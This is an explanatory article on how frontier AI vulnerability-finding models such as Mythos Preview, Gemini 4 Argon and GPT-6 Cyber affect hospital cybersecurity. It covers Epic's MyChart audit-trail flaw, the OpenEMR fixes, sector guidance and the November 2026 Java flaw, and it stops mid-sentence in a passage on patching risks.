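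At first, hospitals couldn't use Mythos Preview or easily learn what it had found. The first partners in Project Glasswing had signed confidentiality agreements, which Anthropic said the partners had asked for. In May, after Congressman Josh Gottheimer urged it to reconsider, Anthropic began letting the partners share findings with outsiders, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Anthropic allows Mythos users to share cyber threats*. A software maker that knew of a flaw could now warn a hospital before the patch was ready, and the hospital could disconnect the affected system from the internet in the meantime. TechTarget reports that each partner decides whether to share.

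Anthropic added healthcare to Project Glasswing on June 2, along with power, water, communications and other industries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes many of the roughly 150 new partners as vendors, meaning companies or nonprofits whose code many other organisations rely on. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. No hospital has nearly that many patients, so the healthcare partners are more likely to be makers of records software or medical devices than hospitals.

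Anthropic hasn't named any hospitals in Glasswing. A spokesperson cited security reasons and said partners were free to identify themselves, according to the Becker's article that Awesome Capital reposted. No hospital seems to have announced that it joined. Tampa General Hospital had volunteered its security chief and was still waiting to hear back. Yale New Haven was getting messages from its suppliers about their own participation. Johns Hopkins Medicine was part of a similar project run by another AI developer, which it couldn't name because of a nondisclosure agreement.

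Richard Mendola, the chief information officer of Johns Hopkins Medicine, expected the next two years to be among the most difficult the sector had faced. He was grateful for healthcare's inclusion but understood why AI companies hesitated to go further, joking that a secret told to 150 people is no longer a secret. The secrecy about members also means that a hospital can't tell whether anyone has checked the software it uses unless the supplier says so.

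### What Epic found

The best-documented use of Mythos in healthcare is at Epic, which had nearly 44% of the American market for hospital records systems in 2025. Judy Faulkner, its chief executive, told a conference in September 2026 that Epic had used the model to look for flaws in its own software (Hook, 2026, *Epic Turns To AI To Patch Security Flaws In Health Records System*). It is unclear whether Epic got the model through Glasswing, though it closely fits Anthropic's description of the new partners.

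Some configurations of MyChart, Epic's patient portal, could let a person view records without the access appearing in the audit trail, according to PYMNTS's *Epic's AI Security Test Exposes Untraceable Patient Data Access*. Hospitals use this log of who opened which record, and when, to catch snooping and to work out whom to notify after a breach. If an intruder left no trace there, the hospital might never discover the breach, and official counts would then miss it.

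Mythos did not establish whether an intruder could also change records unnoticed, according to SC Media's *Epic pauses product development amid cybersecurity concerns*. Christopher Rowland, who covered the story for The New York Times, told Wisconsin Public Radio that this would be worse because someone could delete penicillin allergies from thousands of patients' records, and the hospital wouldn't know which records to distrust.

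Epic paused hundreds of development projects to work on repairs and expected to need about six more weeks, according to Infobae's *Una IA de Anthropic descubre fallas en un sistema de salud* (2026). A day after Faulkner's remarks became public, a spokeswoman said the development schedule had not changed since Epic presented it to customers in August. These statements are consistent if Epic had already planned the pause by August. Neither Faulkner nor the company reported an attack or leak.

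Faulkner disclosed that MyChart had serious flaws before Epic had finished fixing them. Customers had good reason to want to know, and she gave no technical details, but attackers learned of the flaws too, and anyone with a capable AI model now knew to search MyChart for them.

Epic's fixes also don't protect patients' records automatically. Healthcare providers hold the data and run their own installations, so each presumably has to install an update or correct its settings. MyChart holds more than 320 million records, according to Infobae.

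### Flaws that other AI tools found

Hospitals have benefited from defensive AI outside Glasswing too. In April, before the report appeared, AISLE (2026) announced that its AI system had found 38 vulnerabilities in OpenEMR, a free, open-source records system that more than 100,000 medical providers use. Attackers could have used the flaws to read and rewrite patient data. OpenEMR's maintainers patched all 38 and now use AISLE's tool to check new code before releasing it.

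AISLE called all 38 flaws critical in its headline, but only two received that severity rating. The announcement is also partly an advertisement for the tool. Still, the flaws were fixed, and the fixes matter most to clinics in poorer places that rely on OpenEMR and could never have paid for such a search.

At the start of October, Google reported that its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, had found a critical vulnerability in healthcare software that hospitals use worldwide, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). The flaw exposed sensitive personal information. Google didn't name the software or say whether its maker had patched it. Keeping the name secret is normal while a flaw is open, but hospitals couldn't tell from the announcement whether they were affected, so they couldn't act on it.

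Google also said that earlier leading models had missed this flaw. If so, Epic and other software makers will probably have to search their code again whenever a much better model comes out, even if the last search found nothing, because attackers will eventually have that model or one like it.

### Do these programmes help the hospitals that need it most?

The main objection to access programmes is that they help organisations that were already well defended. Epic has the money to run an expensive model over its code and to move developers from hundreds of other projects onto repairs, while a rural hospital has neither the model nor the developers. Rahul Gomes, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Eau Claire, told Wisconsin Public Radio that Epic's resources gave it an advantage in finding security flaws.

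Anthropic's choice of partners partly addresses this. If the maker of a records system fixes a flaw, every customer can install the fix, including hospitals that don't know about Glasswing. By that reasoning, giving the model to one large vendor protects more patients than giving it to a hundred hospitals, which mostly can't change their suppliers' code. OpenEMR shows that the benefit can reach small clinics. Gemini 4 Argon may also help them, since the security company Wiz is using it to scan critical public infrastructure for free.

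The response helps find flaws but doesn't help hospitals install the fixes. A small hospital that takes months to install patches will still get Epic's update late, or it may use a product from a smaller company that hasn't been invited into any programme. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now in checking, disclosing and patching flaws rather than finding them. It plans to shift its support towards that work, but hospitals will still have to decide when a ward can spare its computers.

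The programme is also small compared with the need. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. Even if the number is only 200,000, Glasswing's roughly 200 members are one in a thousand. Anthropic offers non-members Claude Security, which uses its public models to scan code and suggest patches. It also plans to verify many more defenders for specific tasks.

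Gomes was also concerned that hospitals depend on a few products. Epic, Oracle's Cerner and Meditech together have nearly 75% of the American market for electronic records. A flaw in one of these products can expose a very large number of hospitals, although a single repair can also protect them all. Defensive AI reduces this risk only if the vendor finds the flaw before attackers do and hospitals install the repair in time.

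### Guidance from the sector and the government

On August 12, 2026, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) announced a working group to write practical guidance on these models. Its nearly 100 members come from health systems, insurers and technology companies and meet every two weeks, according to *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks* (Hughes, 2026). They plan to produce a risk assessment tool and separate playbooks on defensive and offensive security. The offensive playbook will presumably cover how hospitals can test their own systems.

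Weiss is on the group's leadership council, along with security leaders from Duke Health, Boston Children's Hospital and others, according to CHAI. The council also includes Isaiah Nathaniel of Delaware Valley Community Health, who wants guidance that works for underserved communities. Such guidance would answer some of the criticism of Glasswing if the playbooks include steps a hospital can take without buying anything.

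CHAI promised the playbooks for the end of 2026 and does not appear to have published them by early December. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 about two weeks after CHAI announced the group, so attackers will have had about four months in which they could download the model before the guidance arrives.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council (HSCC), an industry body, has published an 87-page guide. It recommends that each organisation set up a committee of doctors, security staff, lawyers and patient advocates to oversee its use of AI, according to TechTarget's *New HSCC guidance confronts AI cyber risk, champions governance*. The guide is mainly about using AI safely inside a hospital, such as preventing a tool from leaking patient data, but its advice on suppliers and on responding to incidents may also help against outside attackers.

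US government agencies have mostly addressed software security in general, through measures such as CISA's patching deadlines for federal agencies and NIST's redesign of its vulnerability database. The US health department doesn't appear to have issued its own instructions about Mythos-class models. Private hospitals have received advice from several sources but are under no new obligation to patch faster.

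### The Java flaw of November 2026

On November 5, 2026, OpenAI gave a small number of approved security companies access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Calif, an American firm that had found a serious flaw in the programming language PHP a month earlier, used the model to find one in Java. According to ITPro's *Java4Shell*, Calif said that one of its researchers needed an hour to discover the flaw and two more to develop a working exploit, and that the model's work cost less than $200.

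Calif publicly disclosed the flaw on Tuesday, November 17. Oracle, which owns Java, released a patch that day in a scheduled update that fixed 11 vulnerabilities, and CISA called for immediate patching. Anews' *US, Canada, South Korea urge urgent patches for critical Java security flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker could use the flaw to crash a program or, in some cases, take control of it without a password. The flaw affected only certain newer versions of Java on some Intel and AMD processors, so some of the oldest hospital equipment may not have been affected.

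Hospital IT departments were racing to "patch before they hack", said John Riggi, the American Hospital Association's cybersecurity adviser. Inquisitr's *U.S. hospitals patch Java flaw that could allow remote attacks* (2026) reported that they were checking their internal networks, medical devices and anything reachable from the internet. Finding Java was a large part of the work. CISA warned that other companies' products could contain copies not listed separately in an organisation's software inventory. A laboratory results system, for example, might contain Java without the hospital knowing. The hospital would then have to ask the supplier, and perhaps wait for the supplier's update.

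CISA told organisations to start with internet-facing systems and to use temporary safeguards where they couldn't patch at once. A hospital would need to work in the same order for most urgent flaws. For example, it would protect the laboratory's ordering website before a computer that only other machines in the building can reach.

The known effects on hospitals were mild. On November 18 the hospital association said it knew of no disruption except the work of responding. Canada's cyber agency had seen no attacks using the flaw, and the German and Dutch agencies knew of no successful attacks. But it was unclear whether anyone had used the flaw against an American hospital, whether Oracle's own Cerner records systems were affected, and how many hospitals had finished patching. All of these statements came within about a day of the disclosure, which left little time to detect an intruder.

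The case supports giving defenders early access, because an approved company found the flaw and a patch was available the day it became public. But the $200 Calif spent is worrying, because a criminal group with a similar model could afford it too. Others also got results quickly once the flaw was public. ITPro reports that researchers at the security company Blackpoint Cyber crashed a Java program and extracted secrets from its memory.

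Once the patch was released, hospitals still had to install it. At the healthcare median of 58 days in Cobalt's tests, a hospital would install the Java patch on January 14, 2027. Given the publicity, most hospitals probably moved much faster on the systems they knew were exposed. The flaw is more likely to survive into the new year in the copies hidden in suppliers' products.

Rushing to install patches has its own risks. Karolis Kaciulis, an engineer at the security company Surfshark, told Reuters that "patching that much, that quickly, makes systems less stable". If one patch in 200 broke something important, a hospital that installed 40 a month would have a serious problem about every five months, and more often if same-day patching left less time for testing. The hospital can reduce the risk by patching a few machines first and watching them for a few hours, although an attacker who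 already has an exploit can attack the unpatched machines during that time.
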